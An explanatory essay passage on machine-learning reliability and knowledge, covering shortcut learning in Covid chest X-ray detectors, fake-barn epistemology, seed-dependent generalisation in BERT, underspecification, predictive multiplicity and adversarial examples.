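They also built a dataset that should have been fairer, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital, while the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and were taken over a different period.

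The main network was DenseNet-121, a standard design used in some published Covid detectors. Research groups usually published directions for building a model, not the trained model, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built hundreds of variants. Their audit covers these reconstructions, not the exact networks other groups had reported on.

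### The drop at new hospitals

Every network did well on new images from its own dataset. But the networks trained on GitHub and NIH images lost half of their predictive performance when they classified the Valencia images. A model that lost half of its lead over guessing would fall from an AUC of 0.99 to about 0.75. The networks trained on the Valencia images also did badly on the other dataset, even though both kinds of Valencia image came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues had not expected this.

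A drop like this can have other causes. Complex networks may be more likely to pick up accidental patterns, but two simpler models showed the same gap. A more serious possibility is that the task differed between the two datasets. Patients whose X-rays appear in journals probably have visible signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. A network that had properly learned the visible signs would then do worse on the Valencia images even if it used no shortcut. However, the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid.

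### Lettering and shoulders

To find out what the networks were using, they computed saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to an output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the image x with reference images x′, in this case Covid-negative images from the training data. Pixel i gets the value

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here f is the network's output, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over reference images and values of α. The method gradually blends a reference image into the actual one, measures how strongly the output depends on each pixel along the way, and multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel.

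The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show which side of the body is which) and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images. In one Covid-positive image, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners. In another, only the diaphragm stood out. The diaphragm is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the lettering, which clearly has nothing to do with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious of the diaphragm mainly because radiologists do not routinely check it for Covid, but a network could in principle find a real sign there that radiologists overlook.

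Next, they trained a pair of image generators (a CycleGAN), one that turned negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and one that did the reverse. Training penalised the generators if converting an image and then converting it back did not restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The Covid classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the opposite class. Because a conversion could change the lungs and the markers together, this experiment doesn't show which change the classifiers responded to.

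DeGrave and colleagues got a clearer answer by editing the images by hand. In one test, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In another, they moved a Covid-negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images. They measured the change in log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability of Covid. For comparison, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size.

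| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds of Covid | Random edits with a larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker from the negative image put on the positive one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image put on the negative one | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

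These figures come from individual images, so they are not average effects. But in the negative image, the few letters of the marker were enough to make Covid the more likely diagnosis, unless the network had originally put the odds of Covid below one in a million.

Testing at a new hospital will not catch every shortcut. If more men than women have Covid at both hospitals, for example, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray can use it to help predict Covid at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, in images from new hospitals. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of Covid. This is plausible but partly an inference, because they showed that such cues could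 account for some of the performance that remained at new hospitals but did not measure how much.

### Rules that pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats failures like this as examples of one general problem. The paper sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules don't fit the training data. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

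Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A network could tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or position, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind could never show which it used. A simple network learned the position, and it did no better than guessing when the stars and moons were moved around.

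The Covid networks used shortcuts in this sense, since they passed every test on images from their own sources. Geirhos and colleagues also describe an earlier pneumonia classifier that could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, using cues such as a metal token the hospital placed on its scans. Some hospitals had much higher rates of pneumonia than others, so the classifier could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone.

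Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 people, and 30% have pneumonia at the first and 2% at the second. A model that gives everyone at the first hospital the same high score and everyone at the second the same low score has an overall AUC of 0.76. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, so it cannot tell patients with pneumonia from those without it.

Some hospitals really did have more pneumonia patients, so the hospital was weak evidence that a given patient had pneumonia. For the Covid classifiers, by contrast, the lettering predicted the disease only because researchers had combined two unrelated collections.

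Better data can remove some shortcuts. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described networks that are each trained to detect one cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals had neither, though they could still contain other cues, such as lettering.

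Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025, when *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presented a set of free tools for finding such flaws before training. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason why so few early Covid models were fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem is not limited to Covid or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily help. It cites earlier studies for these points, so it is weak evidence of how often the newest diagnostic systems use shortcuts.

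### Why a reliable detector may not provide knowledge

Vandenburgh uses the Covid study to argue that a model can be reliable without deserving trust, where trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient reason to believe what it indicates. Suppose a Covid detector is accurate at the hospital that uses it but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. (Vandenburgh associates extra space with Covid. The negative images in the data actually had more, but this does not affect the argument.) A doctor who believes the detector's outputs is usually right and, according to reliabilism, justified. But whether the doctor is right about a particular patient depends partly on how that patient was positioned, which has nothing to do with the infection. The doctor's belief can therefore be justified and true without being knowledge.

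The luck is in the process itself, as with the overlap rule, so Vandenburgh thinks the case may be closer to the Blue Bus example than to the stopped clock.

A court that knows only the company's share of the buses should keep looking for witnesses and not punish the company yet. A common explanation is that people need to know the answer before they can end an inquiry or act on its result. If so, users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

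This step is open to doubt for actions, because a doctor can properly isolate a patient who has an 80% chance of Covid without knowing that they have it. The argument is stronger for outright belief, when the doctor writes down the diagnosis and stops testing.

According to Vandenburgh, the doctor's belief lacks safety. A patient with healthy lungs could easily have been in the same position, and the detector might then have made the same diagnosis.

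Engineers cannot measure how near such a possibility is just by comparing pixels. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel may change, although the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the two images are identical, but the situation is far from an ordinary day at the hospital.

### An irrelevant variable that does no harm

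Vandenburgh shows with a toy model that a model can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. The toy model has to report whether x is 0 or 1. Its inputs are x and an unrelated variable y, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5.

| x | y | z | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

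The output is always correct. When x and y are both 1, a saliency method would rightly show that y contributed to z, but changing y never changes the output. This depends on the threshold, because if the model output 1 only when z was greater than 1.1, it would be wrong whenever x was 1 and y was 0.

A highlighted marker on a saliency map doesn't prove that a diagnosis was unsafe, since the marker might be harmless. The marker swaps are better evidence, because they changed the odds so much that the output would normally change too.

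### Whether this is fake-barn luck

Shortcut learning resembles the fake-barn case. Relying on the lettering to predict Covid works in one collection of images but fails at the next hospital, much as Henry's way of recognising barns works in most counties but fails in the one with the façades. Both methods depend on their surroundings, and a single correct answer doesn't show that they can fail.

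But relying on the lettering differs from Henry's method in the same way the overlap rule did. Henry is looking at a barn, while a network that relies on the lettering is responding to something other than the disease, even at a hospital where the lettering happens to match the diagnosis every time.

Another of Vandenburgh's examples fits much better. Imagine a detector that reliably tells Covid patients from healthy people by responding to real lung damage, but also labels SARS as Covid. Where SARS is very rare, its Covid diagnoses are safe. At a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. The detector responds to the disease, as Henry responds to the barn, but in both cases a lookalike nearby could easily have led to a mistake.

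Vandenburgh defines nearby possibilities in terms of probability, so whether SARS is nearby depends on how rare it is. Suppose the detector diagnoses Covid in every patient with Covid or SARS, and in no one else. With 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, about 1% of its Covid diagnoses are wrong. With 50 SARS patients, a third are wrong, so SARS is clearly a nearby possibility.

This standard fits poorly with the argument about shoulders. Vandenburgh holds that a shortcut makes an output unsafe even if the situations where it fails almost never occur. His example is a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them. But if only probable situations count as nearby, and gull-like birds of other species rarely appear over water, the output "gull" is safe. The standard would also make the lottery player's belief that the ticket will lose safe, since any one ticket is extremely unlikely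 to win. Vandenburgh could keep the verdict on shortcuts by counting small changes to the scene as nearby, however rare they are. But then it is unclear why replacing a Covid patient with a SARS patient should be a distant possibility at a hospital that seldom sees SARS.

Other versions of the X-ray case differ from both Henry's situation and the SARS detector's. Suppose a new hospital puts the lettering typical of the positive images on all its X-rays, and the network relies mainly on lettering. It will output "Covid" for everyone. A doctor who believes that output for a patient who does have Covid is in the same position as the man with the stopped clock. The pneumonia classifier is close to a pure Blue Bus case, because its output reflects how common pneumonia is at the hospital and gives little information about the patient.

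The actual Covid networks probably used both the lungs and other cues, so their correct diagnoses can't all be classified the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network adds up each cue's contribution to the log-odds and diagnoses Covid if the total is positive. If a patient's lungs contribute +4 and the lettering +2, the network would diagnose Covid even without the lettering, much as the toy model would give the right answer without y. If another patient's lungs contribute −3 and the lettering +6, it would not. If both patients have Covid, both diagnoses are correct, but only the second is correct because of the lettering.

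### Whether Henry lacks knowledge

The comparison with fake barns matters less if Henry knows that he is looking at a barn. Sosa and Murata are unconvinced that environmental luck destroys knowledge altogether, and William Lycan also thinks that people in Henry's position may know. Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne argued in 2005 that the concept of knowledge never consistently implied that Henry doesn't know.

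In *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (2014), Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues gave a story to 234 people on streets and in parks in New Jersey and New York, and kept the responses of the 169 who showed that they had understood it. In the story, Gerald drives through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and the locals have put up house façades to keep tourists coming. He points to a real house and tells his son that it is a house. Participants rated whether he knows this from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). For comparison, others rated whether he knows that he saw a cow.

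The average rating for the house was 4.11 when Gerald had not yet passed any façades and 4.51 when he had passed many. For the cow, the averages were 5.05 and 5.19. Participants were somewhat less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house than about the cow, but they still leaned towards saying he knew. Having already passed many façades made no detectable difference. Participants over 30 gave the house an average of 3.64, compared with 4.89 among younger participants.

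*Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation* (Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm, 2021) repeated the experiment online and did not find the age difference. Of the 348 participants who understood the story, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house, and the figure was the same above and below the median age of 35. Women were more likely to say so than men (72.2% versus 59.8%).

It is less clear what the participants meant by "knows". Bergenholtz and colleagues asked 225 of them whether Gerald also knew that he had seen *more than one* real house. He believes he has, but the story says he has seen only one, along with some façades. Still, 29.3% said that he knew it. They may have been answering from Gerald's point of view, or may count any well-founded conviction as knowledge. Of the remaining participants, only about 53% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house.

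When experimenters gave professional epistemologists stories with the same structure, they too tended to say that the person knows, although textbooks often present the case as a clear example of someone lacking knowledge. The textbooks may have helped create the supposed consensus that the person doesn't know.

Someone who denies that Henry knows may still allow knowledge in a slightly different case. In *Real Knowledge Undermining Luck*, Van Riel (2016) imagines a driver, Simon, whose partner has told him that there is either a barn or a church at a certain crossing. Simon drives through the county of façades, reaches the crossing and sees the real barn. He believes it is a barn because of what he sees, without thinking of his partner's remark. Van Riel judges that Simon knows, although almost any other "barn" in the county would have misled him. He concludes that luck should be judged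 relative to everything that supports a belief, not just the method that produced it.

The same reasoning could help a doctor who uses the SARS-blind detector. Suppose a reliable test has shown that the patient has either Covid or influenza, and the detector can tell those two apart. A positive result from the detector then seems enough for the doctor to know that the patient has Covid, even if there are many SARS patients in the building. The same test would not help with the network that relies on lettering, because the lettering does not distinguish Covid from influenza either.

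If Henry does know, the doctor may not need the extra test, because a correct Covid diagnosis from the SARS-blind detector would give the doctor knowledge even at a hospital full of SARS patients. Yet with 50 SARS patients for every 100 Covid patients, a third of the diagnoses would be wrong, and the doctor could not tell which. Vandenburgh's argument would then need a further requirement, because a model could provide knowledge whenever it was right and still be too error-prone to trust. The verdict on the lettering would not change, because the best reason for saying that Henry knows is that he sees a real barn and recognises it, and a network that relies on lettering does not recognise the disease in any similar way.

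## A hundred training runs with the same score and different rules

The Covid networks learned from data in which the lettering predicted the diagnosis, so relying on the lettering improved their scores. Training data can also fit several rules equally well, and then chance may decide which one a model learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) measured how much chance matters by training the same model 100 times.

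### One hundred copies of BERT

Each run took the same pretrained BERT and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the sentence pairs in MNLI. BERT's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were identical at the start of every run. Only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, differed. The seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT that outputs the label.

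All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI pairs kept out of training. On HANS, the test designed to expose word-overlap rules, they also gave fairly similar results in five of the six categories. The sixth contains hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in a different arrangement and do not follow from it. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, and it varied even more on some types of sentence:

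| Sentence type | Example (the second sentence does not follow) | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
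| "And" | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would get 50%, so even the best run on swaps did only modestly better than chance, and every run failed on passives. None of the 100 had fully learned a sound rule. They differed in how heavily they relied on shared words, but their MNLI scores barely reflected that difference.

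The earlier HANS study reported that BERT got 0% on subject-object swaps. With another seed the figure could have been 66%, so the result was not a fact about BERT in general.

### How a seed can settle the rule

Training reduces the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, training moves downhill in small steps. When there are several valleys of about the same depth, small differences early on can determine which one a run ends up in. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this had happened.

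Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested the idea on the same 100 models. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B and blended them in varying proportions, αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α going from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. At each step they measured the loss L on MNLI pairs. The height of the barrier between the two models is the largest value of

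L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If the blends are no worse than the two originals, there is no barrier, and the models share a valley, or basin. There were no substantial barriers among the five best models on the HANS overlap category or among the five worst, but there were barriers between the two groups.

When Juneja and colleagues sorted all 100 models by a refined version of this measure, they found a large group that averaged 30% on the overlap category and a group of 12 that averaged 10%. The small group's rules seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The large group, in the better basin, mostly contained models with a more sophisticated shortcut. Their rules took some account of grammar but included the constituent heuristic, the assumption that a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit inside it.

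Longer training does not necessarily move a model out of the worse basin. In a related task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, some models near the boundary between the groups moved to the better one with more training, while those near the centre of either group settled more firmly there.

The barriers between the two groups lie on straight lines between models, but Juneja and colleagues found curved paths that connect the groups at nearly constant loss. The basins also don't explain the wide variation within the large group. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups.

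### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. This matters when those models behave differently on other data, because nothing in the pipeline favours the ones that do well there.

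One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the average number of days a person is infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both settings fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. A program that fits only the early data will return one or the other depending on where its search starts.

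D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the sound rule scores worse than the shortcut on the training data. The Covid networks seem to be a structural failure, since the lettering separated the two collections better than the lungs could. Every network trained on those images would probably have much the same defect. The sound rule did not lower BERT's score, which rose slightly on MNLI when the earlier study added HANS-style examples to the training data.

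Their medical examples include a model that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in random starting values at the fine-tuning stage. The copies' AUC, the ranking score used in the X-ray study, varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Chance differences between the two sets of images would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly accurate probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. The samples of models and new-camera images are small, but a clinic that bought a new camera could not have used the standard test to choose among the copies.

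### Counting the disputed answers

Equally accurate models can also disagree about individual cases within the original data. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of this. Both start from a baseline model h₀ and consider every competing model h whose error rate is at most some small amount ε higher. For n cases x₁ to xₙ:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline: (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].
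- *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single competing model disagrees with it: maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the average. Ambiguity can count disagreements from a different competitor in each case, while discrepancy counts only the disagreements from a single competitor.

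Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes/no features, A and B. There are 25 people with each combination, and the right answer is "yes" for those who have exactly one of the features. A model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold can't get all four groups right. Four such models tie for the best score:

| Features | Right answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
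| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Only B | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Only A | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| Both | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

Each model is wrong about one group (in bold), so each has 75% accuracy. Any two models disagree about two groups, so the discrepancy is 50%. With Model 1 as the baseline, the other models together disagree with it about every group: Model 2 about the last two, Model 3 about "only B" and Model 4 about "neither". Every person's answer therefore depends on the choice of model, and the ambiguity is 100%.

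The discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, because two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong. In the example this limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, and the four models reach it. Ambiguity has no such limit. In the COMPAS dataset, which records whether defendants reoffended, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model disagreed with the best one.

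The 100 BERT runs allow a similar calculation. Nobody can search every possible neural network, but *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) approximates both measures from a sample of trained models. Of the 9,815 MNLI test pairs, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and all got 526 wrong. That leaves 2,763 pairs, or 28%, that some runs got right and others got wrong. Whichever run serves as the baseline, at least one other run disagrees with it on each of those pairs, so the ambiguity is at least 28%. It could be as high as 34%, because MNLI has three labels and the runs may have chosen different wrong ones on the 526 pairs they all missed. Two runs disagree on only 6.9% of pairs on average, so comparing just two would make the choice of seed look much less important.

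One response is to give no answer wherever competing models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the ambiguity is then the share of questions left unanswered. For the BERT runs, this would leave about 30% of MNLI pairs unanswered and raise accuracy from 84% to at least 92.5% on the rest. It would do almost nothing for the passive sentences in HANS, where nearly all the runs agree on the wrong answer.

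### Seeds in newer language models

Pretraining a large language model is too expensive to repeat a hundred times, so most of the recent evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their seed. The models learned from statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, which is about as many as one would expect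 in a random sample of 27.

Neither the starting weights nor the data order made a run succeed by itself. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another, a run's original success did not predict how well its weights or its data order would do in the new combination.

They also looked for the difference inside the models. Training a poor model to reproduce a good one's internal activity raised its later accuracy on mixed questions from about 7% to 27–28%. Training it to reproduce the good model's outputs had no such effect, even though the two then agreed more often. A similar experiment worked in two small language models from the Pythia family. So models can have nearly the same outputs and still differ in a way that affects what they can learn next.

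In a larger example, from speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (*Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, 2026) used six seeds to fine-tune a speech model that contains a two-billion-parameter language model. The seeds' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst on Common Voice. With an eight-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the corresponding gaps were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on more, and more varied, data reduced but did not eliminate the seed's influence on how unequally the model treated different groups of speakers.

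Safety behaviour can vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds.

Other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest models never did. This fits RoBERTa's lack of clear groups and suggests that scale and longer pretraining may reduce the problem. But these two studies mostly concern average behaviour, and the BERT runs were also very consistent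 on average.

### A lucky model and a lucky evaluator

Suppose someone trains one more BERT, with seed 101, and it learns to tell subjects from objects perfectly. It outputs "non-entailment" for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" because the sentences differ in who visited whom. This is capacity luck by Carter's grammatical test, because it is a matter of luck that the model *has* a sound rule but, given the rule, no accident that its output *is correct*. A person may be lucky in the same way to have been born with good eyes, and such luck does not by itself rule out knowledge.

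The person who chose the model is in a worse position. An evaluator might train 101 models, pick seed 101 because it has the highest MNLI score, and conclude that it can tell subjects from objects. That conclusion would be true, but a different seed could easily have scored highest, and the evaluator would then have drawn the same conclusion about a model that gets most swapped sentences wrong.

This resembles the case of the diamond expert and the undetectable fakes. A model that has learned very little will get a low MNLI score, just as ordinary fakes fail the expert's test, but neither the score nor the test can distinguish the one chosen from similar alternatives. The evaluator's belief is therefore subject to environmental luck, even though the model's outputs are not. It is a Gettier case if the evaluator had no reason to doubt the test. An evaluator who knew about McCoy and colleagues'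 results would not have been justified in holding the belief.

Choosing the model with the top MNLI score would have avoided the 12 models in the worse basin, which scored at most about 84.2%. But the evaluator would still have ended up with a model from the other group, which averaged 30% on the overlap questions.

Small differences in test scores may also be mostly noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs with the best scores on the first half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. Real differences between seeds appeared mainly when the test images came from a different source than the training images. So an evaluator who compares many fully trained runs on an ordinary test and picks the one with the highest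 score is often choosing by chance.

The evaluator could get better evidence by running HANS, which a sibling that relied on shared words would fail. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found a way to detect the difference with MNLI data alone. They joined the early layers of one BERT run to the late layers of another. If both runs were among the ten best on the overlap questions, or both among the ten worst, the hybrid worked almost as well as the originals. If they joined a good run to a bad one late in the network, accuracy on MNLI dropped significantly. Such a drop shows that two models differ, but the evaluator would need another test to find out which is better.

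How much the evaluator relies on luck also depends on how many training runs produce unsound models. If 99 of every 100 seeds produced a sound model, an evaluator who picked one by its MNLI score could not easily have been wrong about it. The same score could then support knowledge, just as an ordinary test for diamonds does where undetectable fakes are rare.

### Whether other seeds are nearby possibilities

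One may object that the outputs of seed 101 are unsafe after all, because the same method could easily have produced false ones. If someone had typed 102 instead of 101, the resulting model would probably have got the question about the doctor and the lawyer wrong. An even smaller change may be enough. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights can produce as much disagreement between runs as changing the whole seed, although this depends on how long training lasts.

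Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as the same method. Write f for the trained model, x for the question and y(x) for the correct answer:

- If the method is *the trained weights*, f stays fixed and the question varies. The output is safe if f(x′) = y(x′) for nearly every similar question x′.
- If the method is *the training procedure*, the question stays fixed and the model varies. The output is safe if h(x) = y(x) for nearly every model h that the procedure could have produced.

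Jordan's definition of a training algorithm, as everything needed for training except the seed, is a precise version of the second. The two readings can give opposite verdicts:

| Correct output | Method: trained weights | Method: training procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 101 rejects a subject-object swap | Safe, because it also gets similar questions right | Unsafe, because the average run gets 19% of swaps right |
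| One of the 100 runs accepts "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor" | Unsafe if the question with the two people reversed is nearby | Safe, because every run gets at least 99% of such questions right |

For people, the first reading seems more natural. Suppose a surgeon replaces the lens in a woman's eye, and one of the two lenses on the tray has a defect that makes some red things look green. The surgeon happens to pick up the good one. A month later she sees a ripe tomato and believes that it is red. She could easily have had the other lens and a false belief, but she surely knows what colour the tomato is. Her method is looking with the eyes she now has, and the surgeon's choice is part of how she came to have it. (Someone who thinks that Henry doesn't know he sees a barn might hesitate if 99 of 100 lenses had been defective.)

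Philosophers who write about machine learning also tend to vary the circumstances while keeping the model fixed. Grote, Genin and Sullivan report in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that Stefan Buijsman requires a process to be reliable only in a local range around the actual case, as long as the range is wide enough that the link between input and output is not accidental. A model with a sound rule can meet that standard regardless of which rules the models from other training runs learned.

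The second reading is right when training is part of how people get their answers. If a company retrains its model every night with a new seed, and a customer asks the model one question a day, only the training procedure stays the same from one question to the next. A correct answer the day after a lucky night is therefore unsafe, like a correct answer from the calculator that displays random numbers. If the company stops retraining and keeps the lucky model, the same answer becomes safe, even if the customer doesn't know that anything has changed.

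Even then, agreement between seeds would not be enough for knowledge, because varying only the seed cannot reveal a mistake that every run makes. All the runs accept "The actor paid the judge" in the table's second example, but they also accept it when the judge paid the actor.

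## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

All 100 copies of BERT made the same mistake about passive sentences. Separately trained image classifiers also share mistakes, including some that no person would make. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces the best-known one. A network correctly labels a photograph "panda", but after a change to the pixels that people cannot see, it answers "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

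The usual way to make such an image is *projected gradient descent*. A program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's score for a chosen wrong label. It changes all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats this many times, keeping the overall change below a fixed limit. The altered image often fools other networks too, frequently into giving the same wrong label, an effect researchers call *transfer*.

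The pattern that makes a network mistake a panda for a gibbon may be one that it also uses to recognise ordinary gibbons. If so, even its correct answers may depend on something no person would recognise as a reason. Many researchers at first thought that these errors came from networks fitting random noise in their training data.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for this second explanation. They consider images x from two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With E for the average over all images, they define:

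- A feature is *ρ-useful* if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is greater than 0. On average, its sign then agrees with the label.
- It is *γ-robustly useful* if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is greater than 0. The minimum is over every change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to the image.
- It is a *useful, non-robust feature* if it is useful but the second average is negative, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

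*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the robust usefulness of a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of pixel values, is its ordinary usefulness minus the largest shift an attacker can cause. If the attacker can shift two features by 0.5 each, one with a usefulness of 0.8 keeps 0.3 under attack, while one with a usefulness of 0.3 falls to −0.2. Ordinary training distinguishes them only by their ordinary usefulness, so a network will normally use both.

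### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, cats and frogs, to show that non-robust features exist in real photographs. They first trained a network normally. They then gave each training image a new label and altered the image slightly until the network output that label. To a person, the altered pictures look mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

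Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. In one version the labels were random, so the visible animal was almost no help in predicting the label. In the other the labels followed a fixed rule, under which every dog might become a "cat". A network that relied on the visible animal would then wrongly label ordinary dogs "cat" as well. They also ran both versions on a restricted set of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

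| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

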